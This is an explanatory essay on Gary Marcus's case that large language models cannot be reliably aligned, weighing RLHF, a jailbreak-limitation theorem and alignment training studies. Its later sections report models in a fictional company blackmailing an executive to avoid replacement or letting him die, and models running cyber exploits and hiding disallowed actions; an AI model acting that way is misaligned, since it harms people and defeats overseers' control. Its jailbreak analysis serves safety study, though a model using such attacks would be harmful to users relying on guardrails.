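# Gary Marcus on why large language models cannot be reliably aligned

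## Before ChatGPT: why Marcus held that language models have no values to align

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, author and entrepreneur who argues that nobody can make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reliably follow human values. He has a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences from MIT and is an emeritus professor at New York University. In Undark's *Why Mastering Language Is So Difficult for AI* (2022), an interview published weeks before ChatGPT's release, he argued that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, has inherent limitations. He also co-founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought, and has testified on AI before the US Senate, according to Freethink's *AI skeptic Gary Marcus on AI’s moral and technical shortcomings*. He still regularly takes part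 in the public debate. PBS News interviewed him in *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), on the day in September when technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units. Training sets the strengths of the connections, called weights. In the first stage, the network is trained only to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. It can then write a whole reply by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. In *Doctor GPT-3*, Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire liken one such model, GPT-3, to the autocomplete in an email program. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, with 175 billion adjustable numbers, after training it on books and much of the internet. Developers now train such networks further so that they act as assistants.

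Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend and within the values they set. Much of this work on LLMs is done late in training, for example by adjusting the model towards answers that people rate highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Marcus's objection concerns what the network contains after the first stage of training, and he held a version of it two decades before GPT-3.

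### A network that could not copy odd numbers

As a graduate student, Marcus worked with the psychologist Steven Pinker on how children learn the English past tense. One school of researchers held that the mind needs no symbols or rules such as "add -ed", because a network of connected units could learn the pattern from examples. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), Marcus asked how such networks handle cases unlike the examples they had learned from.

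Marcus trained a neural network to copy numbers written as ten binary digits. It had ten input units, ten output units and ten "hidden" units in between. In one condition he trained it on all 1,024 possible patterns, and it learned to copy them all. In the other he used only even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so no example had a 1 in the last place. When he then tested the network on odd numbers, it returned nine ones and a zero for a string of ten ones. He changed the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of hidden layers and the order of the examples, but the network still failed. He also informally gave adults a five-digit version of the puzzle, and they consistently copied the final 1.

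Marcus made the failure predictable by defining a *training space*. A new case lies inside this space if each of its digits has appeared in that position in training, even if the combination is new. For a network trained on 101 and 011, 111 lies inside the space, but 110 lies outside because the third digit was never 0. Informally, generalising inside the space is interpolation, and generalising outside it is extrapolation. In a much later interview, Communications of the ACM's *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Marcus added that his networks had handled some even numbers missing from their training, so they could interpolate.

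The cause is the training rule, back-propagation, which changes each weight a little after each example. For a connection from unit *a* to output unit *j*:

change in weight = learning rate × (target for *j* − output of *j*) × output of *j* × (1 − output of *j*) × activation of *a*

The rule for connections further back has the same last factor. Since the last input digit was 0 in every even number, that factor was always 0 for the connections leaving the last input unit, and their weights stayed at their random starting values. The target for the last output digit was also always 0, so training pushed the last output unit towards 0. The formula doesn't include the other nine output units, so whatever they had learned about copying could not carry over to the tenth.

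More examples of the same kind do not help. Marcus trained a second type of network, which predicts the next word, on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". It could not complete "a blicket is a" with the made-up word, and by his analysis it would fail on the thousandth word after training on 999. Familiarity with the digit from another task does not help either. He taught a network to copy all ten digits and then to reverse strings using only even numbers, but it did not extend the reversal to odd ones.

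Marcus called the network's answer a reasonable induction, since the last digit was 0 in every example and there is no logical reason to rule out the rule "copy nine digits and write 0". But he objected that people generalise differently. He also named several neural networks that do not have this limit. They have built-in machinery for variables, consisting of a slot that can hold any item and operations such as "copy" that work on whatever the slot holds. He denied that the popular training methods could supply this machinery by themselves.

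The 1998 proof covers networks in which training adjusts each weight independently, as just described, and it cannot settle the question for LLMs. Google introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, almost twenty years later, and present-day LLMs easily complete "a blicket is a". The boundary of the training space is also harder to draw for LLMs, because nearly every word occurs somewhere in the training text. The reversal experiment gives Marcus a partial answer, since a word can be familiar from many contexts and still be new to the task at hand. By 2021 he was stating the distinction more loosely, saying that these systems do well when new data are close enough to the old data and poorly when they are not. His example was self-driving cars that manage ordinary roads but fail in unfamiliar situations. This problem is usually called distribution shift. The claim that LLMs have it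 needs to be tested on each model separately.

### A command with nothing to attach to

In a 2021 Carnegie Council podcast interview, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, Marcus extended the argument to values. He said that machine-learning researchers want their systems to learn everything from raw data, so nobody builds in any values or any understanding of how the world works. A model trained on internet text, he argued, then reproduces what is in the text, including abuse. Its makers cannot fix this by programming in "Don't say anything mean-spirited", because the system does not understand the phrase and has no way to evaluate a sentence against it.

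In Marcus's terms, language models lack top-down knowledge of what kinds of things there are, what they can do and why. Someone who sees ripples in a stream that look like a car does not conclude that there is a car, because cars don't float. GPT-3 was very good at the bottom-up part, the correlations between words. But whether a remark is mean depends on who hears it and how it affects them, so Marcus considered word correlations a poor proxy for meanness. He also asked GPT-3 whether it was a person and then whether it was a computer, and it answered yes both times. He took this to show that the model kept no record of its last answer that would let it detect the contradiction.

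Marcus called the work on toxic language "Band-Aids" because he thought researchers were covering up individual bad outputs in a system whose architecture was wrong for the job. He predicted that this approach would never solve the toxicity problem.

As his main example, Marcus said that somebody had applied GPT-3 to suicide prevention, and that when a user asked whether killing themselves was a good idea, the model answered, "I think you should."

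The exchange comes from *Doctor GPT-3*, written by Riera and two colleagues at Nabla, a healthcare technology firm that IndiaAI's *This bot actually suggests patients to kill themselves* (2020) places in Paris. They tried GPT-3 on six uses, from booking appointments to diagnosis, including mental health support. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, describes the person in the chat as a mock patient. According to another report there, the tester wrote of feeling very bad and wanting to die, and GPT-3 offered to help. It gave the reply that Marcus quotes only after the tester asked, "Should I kill myself?" So Marcus had the reply right but the setting somewhat wrong, because this was a company's experiment and no suicide-prevention service was behind it. OpenAI's guidelines already listed the diagnosis of psychiatric conditions as an unsupported use.

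Marcus was interested in why no programmer could simply rule such an answer out. If a helpline kept its replies in a database and labeled each with what it advises, a query could find the replies that fit the question and leave out any labeled "encourages suicide". The exclusion would work for every caller and every wording because it operates on the label. GPT-3 has no table of replies or labels to query. It uses 175 billion numbers to produce an answer word by word, based on which words are probable after the ones before them. Riera and colleagues drew much the same contrast with Eliza, a 1966 program that conversed by pattern-matching rules. They wrote that the rules in such a system fully control the response, and one can be certain that nothing harmful will come out.

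The contrast describes GPT-3 fairly but slightly overstates what a database can do, since a database of free text could answer Marcus's query only if someone had labelled the text. He also went too far in saying that there is no way to build a validity check, because a developer can add a second program to block the model's bad replies. But that program has the same problem as the model, because it must recognise encouragement to suicide in words that nobody listed beforehand.

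One exchange cannot show how often GPT-3 would have answered like this. Riera and colleagues found that rewording a question could change the answer greatly. At a high "temperature", a setting that makes word choice more random, GPT-3 gave opposite answers to the same input. Their test still shows that the reply was possible, which is enough to rule out using the model for a helpline. The model they used had no RLHF, so its behaviour is evidence about models in 2020, not today's assistants.

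### Why a rule against harm needs common sense

Two years earlier, Marcus had considered whether the rule would work if someone could write it into the machine. In their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who specialises in commonsense reasoning, argued that AI needs common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and consequences that humans take for granted. McLaughlin, in a short notice also headed *Rebooting AI*, explains the link to values by saying that if a machine understands time, space and causality, researchers can program it to follow a general instruction, such as not to injure a human being.

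The instruction comes from the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. If a kitchen robot has left a pan of hot oil near the edge of a table while a toddler is in the room, it can see that the law applies only by working out that the child can reach the handle, that pulling it would tip the pan, and that hot oil burns. Because the law covers inaction, the robot must also work out what will happen if it does nothing. In *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, a *New York Times* article, Marcus and Davis (2019) held that a system limited to statistical correlation "can't conceptualize harm". As evidence, they wrote that a young child who sees a cheese grater for the first time can figure out what the sharp holes are for, but that no AI of the day could properly relate an object's shape to its function.

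The philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined a powerful machine that is ordered to make paper clips and turns the whole world into them, people included. Marcus and Davis thought that such worries came largely from extrapolating today's mindless systems, and would fade once machines had common sense and rich concepts. Davis had already made a similar argument against Bostrom in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), where he disputed that implementing ethical behaviour is especially difficult.

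This is a weak point, because understanding harm allows a system to apply a rule against it but does not give the rule priority over the system's other aims. That priority has to come from the programmer in a hand-written program, or from training in a trained network. Marcus did see that understanding would not be enough. In the interview that accompanies the book excerpt in The Economist's *Don’t trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*, he said that society would eventually have to mandate a set of innate values. He argued that a household robot should recognise the value of human life before it leaves the factory, and that its values should not be left to whatever its training data happen to contain. He was not then worried about machines seizing control, remarking that calculators beat people at arithmetic but have shown no interest in taking over. His concern in 2019 was unreliable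 software in places such as cars and hospitals.

### The argument in premises

Marcus did not set the argument out formally. Assembled from these works, it has five premises:

1. An LLM gets what it has from patterns in its training data, and nobody writes in values or knowledge of the world. *Empirical.* This describes GPT-3 well. It fits later models less well, since their developers train them towards chosen behaviour.
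2. Learning such patterns does not produce a representation of people, things and consequences that the system can reason over. *Empirical*, and the most contested of the five.
3. Networks of this kind do well on cases close to their training data and badly on distant ones. *Empirical* for LLMs, though Marcus proved a strict version for the networks of 1998.
4. To obey a norm such as "do no harm" reliably in new situations, a system must represent harm and work out what would cause it. *Mostly conceptual*, although very broad training might turn out to secure obedience by some other route.
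5. People will use LLMs in situations far from any that the developers trained or corrected them on. *Empirical.*

The second and fourth premises imply that an LLM contains nothing for a norm to attach to. By the third premise, a correction will hold only for cases similar to those developers corrected, and by the fifth, this will not be enough. Therefore, LLMs cannot be reliably aligned.

The second premise conflates two claims, as Marcus did in the Carnegie Council interview. He said that GPT-3 has no "interpretable" inner representation, and soon afterwards that there is no representation there. The first claim is that the network has no *explicit* representation of values, meaning no stored rule or label that a person could read, query or edit. The second is that it has *no representation at all*, so nothing in its internal activity corresponds to harm or meanness.

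Marcus's 1998 paper describes a network trained on sentences in which "John" and "Bill" occur in the same contexts. The network's internal activity for the two names becomes nearly identical, so it treats them as alike even though nobody programmed in a category or a lookup table. Marcus denied that such groupings are genuine categories, arguing that they reflect only the contexts in which words appear.

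Researchers who find a pattern of activity for harm inside an LLM therefore refute the second claim but not the first, because a pattern that takes an experiment to find is not a rule that anyone can edit. The first claim alone, however, gives the conclusion only weak support. The 1998 paper cites children under two who apply a grammatical rule they could hardly put into words, so following a rule does not require stating it explicitly. To get from either claim to unreliable behaviour, Marcus must also argue that whatever an LLM does represent stops governing its output in unfamiliar cases.

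## From 2022: whether RLHF and guardrails only patch the surface

The GPT-3 model that answered Nabla's mock patient had not been trained to behave well. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, had been, and it usually refused when users asked for hate speech or bomb-making instructions. Marcus argued that ChatGPT was still not aligned, because RLHF and other guardrails (any training, instructions or filters meant to stop harmful output) work only on the surface.

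### How RLHF changes the odds

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), the philosopher Raphaël Millière describes the usual RLHF procedure. Developers collect prompts that are likely to draw out bad behaviour and sample several replies to each. Human raters compare the replies and pick those that better fit the chosen norms, usually helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score replies. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the LLM to produce replies that score highly.

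In the standard version, the gap between two scores reflects how often raters would prefer one reply to the other. Equal scores mean an even split, and a gap of 5 means raters would choose the higher-scoring reply about 99.3% of the time.

The reward model only approximates the raters, so an LLM that chased its score without limit could end up writing strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting from the original model. Training tries to maximise the average of

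r(x,y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here r(x,y) is the score of reply *y* to prompt *x*, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that reply, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave it. The number β sets the cost of drifting. The best possible solution is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)

Each reply's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with the reply's score, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

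Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply to some prompt 20% of the time, and the reward model scores that reply 5 points below the harmless alternative. At β = 1, the harmful reply's weight falls from 0.2 to 0.2 × e^−5, or about 0.0013, while the harmless reply's weight stays at 0.8. The probability of a harmful reply is then about 0.17%. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, β = 5, it would be 8.4%. If somebody rewords the request so that the reward model scores both replies equally, both weights are multiplied by the same factor and the probability of a harmful reply returns to 20%.

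The factor is never zero, so this kind of training makes a reply rarer but not impossible. The size of the reduction depends on the reward model, which was trained on a limited number of comparisons.

But the formula treats each prompt separately, while in real training the same weights produce the answers to every prompt, so a correction on one prompt also changes the answers to others that no rater saw. In Marcus's 1998 copying network, nothing learned about nine digits carried over to the tenth. Whether corrections carry over in an LLM has to be tested experimentally.

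### "Invariably superficial"

In a February 2023 newsletter essay, *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT’s Darkness*, Marcus compared ChatGPT with Galactica, a Meta model that produced toxic text with almost no effort from the user and that Meta withdrew within days. He attributed the difference to ChatGPT's guardrails, which he accepted worked most of the time. But he argued that they relied on text similarity, with ChatGPT matching the words of a prompt against the words in its training data, some from the internet and some judged by human raters, and never reasoning about right and wrong. He therefore thought it a mistake to credit the model with any moral or political outlook, "woke" or otherwise, since different wording could bring out the opposite one.

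Marcus's evidence came from people who had set out to break the guardrails. Shira Eisenberg got ChatGPT to produce violent suggestions, and a software engineer, Shawn Oakley, got it to write conspiracy theories and vaccine misinformation backed by invented studies. Marcus expected OpenAI to patch Eisenberg's example once it was public, but he expected others to turn up soon "because the patches are invariably superficial". This was his "Band-Aid" complaint of 2021, now applied to RLHF. He concluded that people were "kidding" themselves if they hoped to align such systems with finite amounts of data.

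The examples show that a determined user could get past the guardrails, but not how often an ordinary user would, or that text similarity is the cause. A model with some grasp of harm might fail on the same prompts if it were bad at detecting manipulation.

In a 2024 post on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its guardrails should prevent, Marcus made an argument that does not depend on the text-similarity explanation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had just reported a new type of attack. Marcus wrote that developers patch some of these attacks, but there will very likely always be more, and nobody has a complete list. Since nobody knows exactly how LLMs work, nobody can give strong guarantees about them. That is a good reason not to give an LLM full access to somebody's computer, the use that worried him, but a weaker reason to think that LLMs will behave badly, because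 a system can be dependable even if nobody can prove it.

On Christmas Day 2022, in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, Marcus made seven predictions about OpenAI's next model. One was that alignment would remain a "critical, unsolved problem" because the model would still be unable to keep its output reliably within a shared set of human values. He expected people to discover hidden bias within days or months, and he expected some of the model's advice to be very bad. He also predicted that guardrails would sometimes be too weak to stop jailbreaks and sometimes so strict that the model refused reasonable requests.

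In a post about GPT-4's release that Communications of the ACM republished, Marcus called the model amazing and also a failure, and wrote that "alignment is still shaky". Before the release of GPT-5, he republished his GPT-4 predictions as *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*. He changed the 4 to a 5 and trimmed a few lines, but kept the alignment prediction word for word. He told readers at the end that the copying was deliberate.

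It is hard to see how that prediction could have failed, because Marcus set no threshold for "reliably". A model that went wrong once in a million conversations might still confirm it. His prediction about guardrails is more useful because it names two opposite errors, allowing harmful requests and blocking innocent ones. If a guardrail relies on surface wording, tightening it will block more requests of both kinds. A model that can tell them apart should be able to reduce both errors at once.

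### Why a small remainder is enough for an attacker

In the worked example, RLHF left the harmful reply with a probability of 0.17%. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can exploit any remaining probability, however small.

They treat an LLM as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved, and give every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. The ill-behaved source has a weight α, which may be tiny but must be above zero. Its average score must stay at or below some negative number γ, whatever prompt comes first. The two sources must also remain distinguishable: each further sentence drawn from the ill-behaved source must carry, on average, more than a fixed amount of evidence, *d*, that it came from there. (Wolf and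 colleagues call this amount β, but it has nothing to do with the β of RLHF.)

The attacker writes a prompt that reads like the ill-behaved source. An LLM continues a text in keeping with what came before, so each such sentence moves weight from the well-behaved source to the other. For any small margin ε, there is a prompt of

(1/*d*) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. Because α appears only inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour rarer does little to hold up an attacker. If *d* is 5, making the ill-behaved source a million times rarer adds fewer than three sentences to this length.

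Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B chat, a Meta model trained with RLHF. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved part of a real model, so as a stand-in they trained a copy to show the negative side of a trait called agreeableness. They fed sentences from the copy to the original. They estimated that the turning point would come after about three sentences, and the original lost its good behaviour at around that length. A preset instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that *d* was one-fifth as large in the model before RLHF. This hints that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to pick out with a prompt, though they left that as a conjecture.

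The theorem is the best support for Marcus's claim that there will always be another jailbreak, but it doesn't support his explanation. The proof doesn't depend on text similarity or on a missing model of the world. It would apply equally to a model with a rich understanding of harm, if the model's output divided into two sources in this way. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether real LLMs divide like that, and they note that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail. The theorem also concerns people who set out to misalign a model, while Marcus's argument includes ordinary users in unusual situations.

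### When norms conflict

Millière has given two explanations of why jailbreaks keep working. In *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023), he traced the weakness to in-context learning, an LLM's ability to learn a task from examples or instructions in the prompt without a change to its weights. Developers cannot simply remove this ability, because it is much of what makes LLMs useful. Millière concluded that the problem is intrinsically hard to solve without severely reducing what the models can do.

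By 2025 Millière was putting more weight on the norms themselves. Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can conflict. For example, refusing a risky request is unhelpful, and withholding dangerous knowledge can be less than honest. Millière argues that most jailbreaks exploit such conflicts to get the model to violate one of its norms. Con artists use similar tricks on people, but he argues, drawing on moral psychology, that people are generally better at resisting them because they can override a first reaction and deliberate about which norm matters more in the situation. In his view, current training gives an LLM only "shallow" dispositions to respond safely to particular prompts, with no general way to resolve a conflict. He adds that models trained to reason before they answer have not solved the problem and may have new weaknesses.

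A single reward model combines several norms into one number, so nothing in the RLHF formula ranks harmlessness above helpfulness. In the worked example, if a prompt makes the harmful reply look helpful enough to shrink the reward gap from 5 points to 1, the probability of that reply rises from 0.17% to 8.4%, even though the reward model still scores the harmless reply higher.

Millière agrees with Marcus that current alignment is shallow, but he diagnoses the problem differently. He defines alignment by behaviour and takes no position on what it would mean for an LLM to have moral values. His account also requires the model to be somewhat sensitive to the norms of helpfulness and harmlessness, since a conflict between them could not otherwise sway it. That is hard to reconcile with Marcus's picture of a system that responds only to similar strings of words.

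### Whether a fix carries over

If patches are always superficial, a model trained to behave well in one kind of situation should still misbehave in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Earlier work had shown that models from several companies, placed as agents in fictional dilemmas, sometimes chose actions such as blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training on different sets of text and measured how often it still took the unethical option, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime. They measured the size of the training sets in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

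| Extra training | Amount of text | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with the AI declining the unethical option | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also giving ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

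In the second row, about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down nearly the same temptation as in the test made only a modest difference, as Marcus would expect. The last row does not fit his view. In those conversations the AI only advises a person and makes no decision of its own, so the text is much less like the test, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much test-like material. If only similarity of wording mattered, the test-like examples should have worked much better.

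The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude draft each reply and then rewrite it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of unethical choices was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

Kutasov and colleagues then used automated audits that cover a wider range of misbehaviour than the test. In these audits, training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike its training. This is the superficial patch that Marcus described, and Kutasov and colleagues point out a further danger, that the test no longer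 works as a warning while the wider problem remains.

Their explanation of the original failure also supports Marcus's argument. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chat. They think that when a story gave the model tools and let it act, it fell back on expectations about AIs from its first stage of training, many of which came from science fiction. This is distribution shift, the third premise of Marcus's argument. Sonnet 4 also chose sabotage more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. A name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong, so at least part of the model's good behaviour depended on a superficial cue.

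Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution together with stories of AIs behaving well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less successful attempt at something similar. OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing the aligned action, and another on the same number about AIs choosing the misaligned one. The first model did better on multiple-choice questions close to those documents, but the two did not differ consistently on more realistic chat and agent tests. OpenAI used different documents and a model with no safety training, so the result does not contradict Anthropic's, but it does show that training on many good examples is not enough to make the good behavior carry over to other situations.

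Fixes seem to generalise better when they are developed against several different tests of a problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods against ten problems, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks. The agents had to improve a small model on three to five different tests of a problem at once, which for jailbreaks covered three kinds of attack. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not generalise. Beating an untrained model is a weak standard, and the main experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. But the results are hard to reconcile with "invariably", and they include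 jailbreaks, the failure that Marcus wrote about most.

Better training has not ended misbehaviour outside the tests. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Kutasov and colleagues had reported their results seven months earlier, and their company has used their methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5. Lindsey's report supports Marcus's practical point that safety training has not made these models reliable, though it does not by itself show that a particular fix failed to carry over beyond the tests. It also does not support his reason, that the model contains nothing except text similarity. Lindsey writes that investigations of Claude's misbehaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it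 acted, and his team studies its internal activity to find out.

Marcus's conclusion about reliability may still be right even if some patches change more than surface behavior, because developers would still need to know in advance which fixes will keep working. Kutasov and colleagues admit that they do not fully understand why their methods work, which limits how well they can predict the effects in new settings. They also say that a score of zero on their tests does not guarantee safety in every situation.

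## From 2025: world models, agents and instructions that are not kept

By 2025 companies were turning LLMs into agents, which can use tools such as email as well as write text. This made ignored instructions more dangerous, because an agent can delete files or send a threat where a chatbot would produce a bad paragraph. In two essays published six days apart that June, Marcus argued that developers could not get LLMs to keep to their instructions. He also explained more fully than before that he thought this was because LLMs have no model of the world to apply an instruction to.

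### A rule recited and then broken

In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus (2025) defined a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representation of some set of things in some part of the world. His examples are a database of people's addresses, a video game's record of where each character is, and a wandering ant's running record of its position, which it uses to go straight home.

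His main example was chess. Conventional chess software stores the position of every piece and updates it after each move. An LLM has no such record, but its training text contains so many games that it can play the opening by producing common continuations. By the middle of a game, most positions are new, and the LLM begins to make illegal moves. ChatGPT gave Marcus a clear and correct explanation that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it tried to make that move in a game that a reader sent him. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist, tested o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, and found that it made illegal moves after four and six moves.

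In mid-2026, even the best LLMs still lost some chess games by making illegal moves. They did much better when a program listed the legal moves for them, so their difficulty is probably more with working out which moves are legal than with general knowledge of chess.

Marcus thought that safety instructions fail in the same way. In Claude's system prompt, a hidden text that comes before every conversation, Anthropic instructed it not to provide information that could help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A researcher used a jailbreak to get such information from it anyway. Marcus thought this happened because Claude cannot connect the words "biological weapons" to a model of human biology or of the conversation it is in, so it cannot track what would follow from an act or tell whether the act would do harm.

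The comparison with chess is limited because ChatGPT moved its queen illegally without being tricked, whereas the weapons failure took a jailbreak. A jailbreak might also work on a model that understood harm.

### Approximate models

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had disputed the idea behind this argument in June 2022. He was answering *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, in which Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than its predecessor but saw no sign that it had acquired "cognitive models of the world". Alexander replied that people have world models only in the loose sense that their messy thought patterns approximate one when they work well. He put some of Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. He argued that the child runs the same mental processes as an adult, only less well, and isn't missing a part of her brain.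 If pattern-matching can grow into world-modelling in a person, he reasoned, it might do so in a larger network too, though his confidence in this picture was close to 50-50.

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that human weakness is the wrong standard. People are bad at arithmetic, he argued, but nobody could cite a machine's arithmetic errors as proof of having built artificial general intelligence (AGI). He put the chance that AGI will need symbol manipulation at 80%, compared with Alexander's 34%.

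Marcus is right that a machine in charge of something important should not get credit for making human mistakes. But his argument about values still has a problem, because people mostly keep to norms using approximate models. An explicit, database-like model may therefore not be necessary for keeping to them. Explicit models also have a poor record outside small domains. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, could answer questions about blocks on a tabletop, but according to Quanta Magazine, hand-built models of this sort could not scale up to more realistic settings.

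Researchers can look for approximate models inside a network. Marcus mentioned one solid result, from January 2023, on the board game Othello, though he called the world model in it "alleged". The network had learned only from lists of moves. The researchers trained a probe, a small program that reads information off a network's internal activity, and used it to identify what was on each square. When they changed the activity to represent a different board, the network's moves changed to match. Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this for a more complicated game, but Adam Karvonen had done it for chess in 2024. Each network was trained on only one game, so neither result shows that a general-purpose LLM keeps track of a board.

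In a note, Marcus cites a paper by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt that is closer to the question of alignment. They gave an LLM short texts such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." and built probes that recover who has which job from the model's activity. The hard part is binding, since the activity must link Greg with nurse and not with physicist. They trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked when the researchers retold the facts as short stories or translated them into Spanish. They then created three situations in which the model's answers contradicted the text: a malicious instruction in the prompt, a hidden trigger planted in training, and questions that invited gender stereotypes. In all three, the probes still tended to recover the correct facts.

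Marcus accepted that a model may encode a few simple facts correctly and still output them wrongly, but he expected the encoding itself to fail as the facts became more numerous and complex. He may be right, since the experiment used a small, closed set of facts. Still, the result counts against the claim that LLMs contain no representation of the world. It also suggests that if the right information is already inside the model, adding a world model will not help unless something makes the output follow it.

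A learned model can also work well enough that its faults go unnoticed. Communications of the ACM's *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding* describes a 2024 study in which a network gave almost perfect driving directions for New York. The street map implied by its answers contained roads that do not exist, and its directions got much worse when the researchers closed some streets.

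However, Marcus underestimated how much LLMs can do without an explicit world model. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that systems unable to solve an eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, were not going to "solve physics". In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, the model worked largely on its own to complete one of them, a calculation about black holes in very small universes that had been too laborious for physicists to finish in 2003.

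The result covers only two physics problems, but it is hard to reconcile with Marcus's statement that everything LLMs do is mimicry. It is weaker evidence about norms. In a long calculation, the model can write down each intermediate result and read it back, so the text partly replaces a stored board, but whether an email will hurt somebody often depends on facts that nobody has written down.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

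Marcus's *LLMs: Dishonest, unpredictable and potentially dangerous* (2025), the earlier of the two June essays, collected cases of models failing to follow instructions. He wrote that LLMs had had this problem from the start and that it "is not getting better". He saw "zero chance" of slowing the AI race and thought the best hope was to build alternatives to LLMs.

His most serious evidence came from *Agentic misalignment*, a report Anthropic published that month. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an agent that handled a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, the system prompt told Alex to serve American interests. The emails then showed that the company was moving away from that goal, that an executive called Kyle was about to replace Alex with a system that had the opposite goal, and that Kyle was having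 an affair. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times per model and counted how often each one used the affair to blackmail Kyle.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Eleven of the sixteen models did so in at least 65% of runs. GPT-4o did so in 15%, and Llama 4 Maverick never did until a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. Either the threat of replacement or the conflict of goals was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models. Anthropic found no harmful behaviour when neither was present.

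Anthropic also tried directly commanding the models not to do such things, which made the harmful choices rarer, but the models often disobeyed. In a more extreme scenario, the model could let Kyle die. LawAI reports in a commentary that DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. Marcus had this scenario in mind when he wrote that an LLM "might be prepared to kill a human".

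Anthropic explained that the setting was highly artificial. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the rest of the board was out of reach and that his likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic closed off the honest options so that misbehaviour would take a single, easily counted form. The 96% rate therefore applies to a scenario in which blackmail looks like the only way to succeed. Models generally preferred ethical routes when they had them, and Anthropic knew of no such misbehaviour in real use.

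Marcus was right that instructions had failed, but his explanation fits the study badly. To write the threat, a model had to connect an affair in one email with a shutdown in another and predict that Kyle would give way to save his marriage. The models' written reasoning acknowledged the ethical constraints before they went ahead. Marcus warned in the same essay against reading intentions into such text, which he regards as words that fit the context. Even if he is right, the models represented harm well enough to threaten it, but nothing in them gave the rule against blackmail priority over the goal.

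### "Don't hallucinate" and "don't do harm"

At an Axios event in December 2025, Marcus said of LLMs that "you can't really align them", and again pointed to their lack of world models. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* gives his two examples. Developers tell a model not to hallucinate (make things up), but it still does. They tell it not to harm humans, but it does that too, "or at least potentially".

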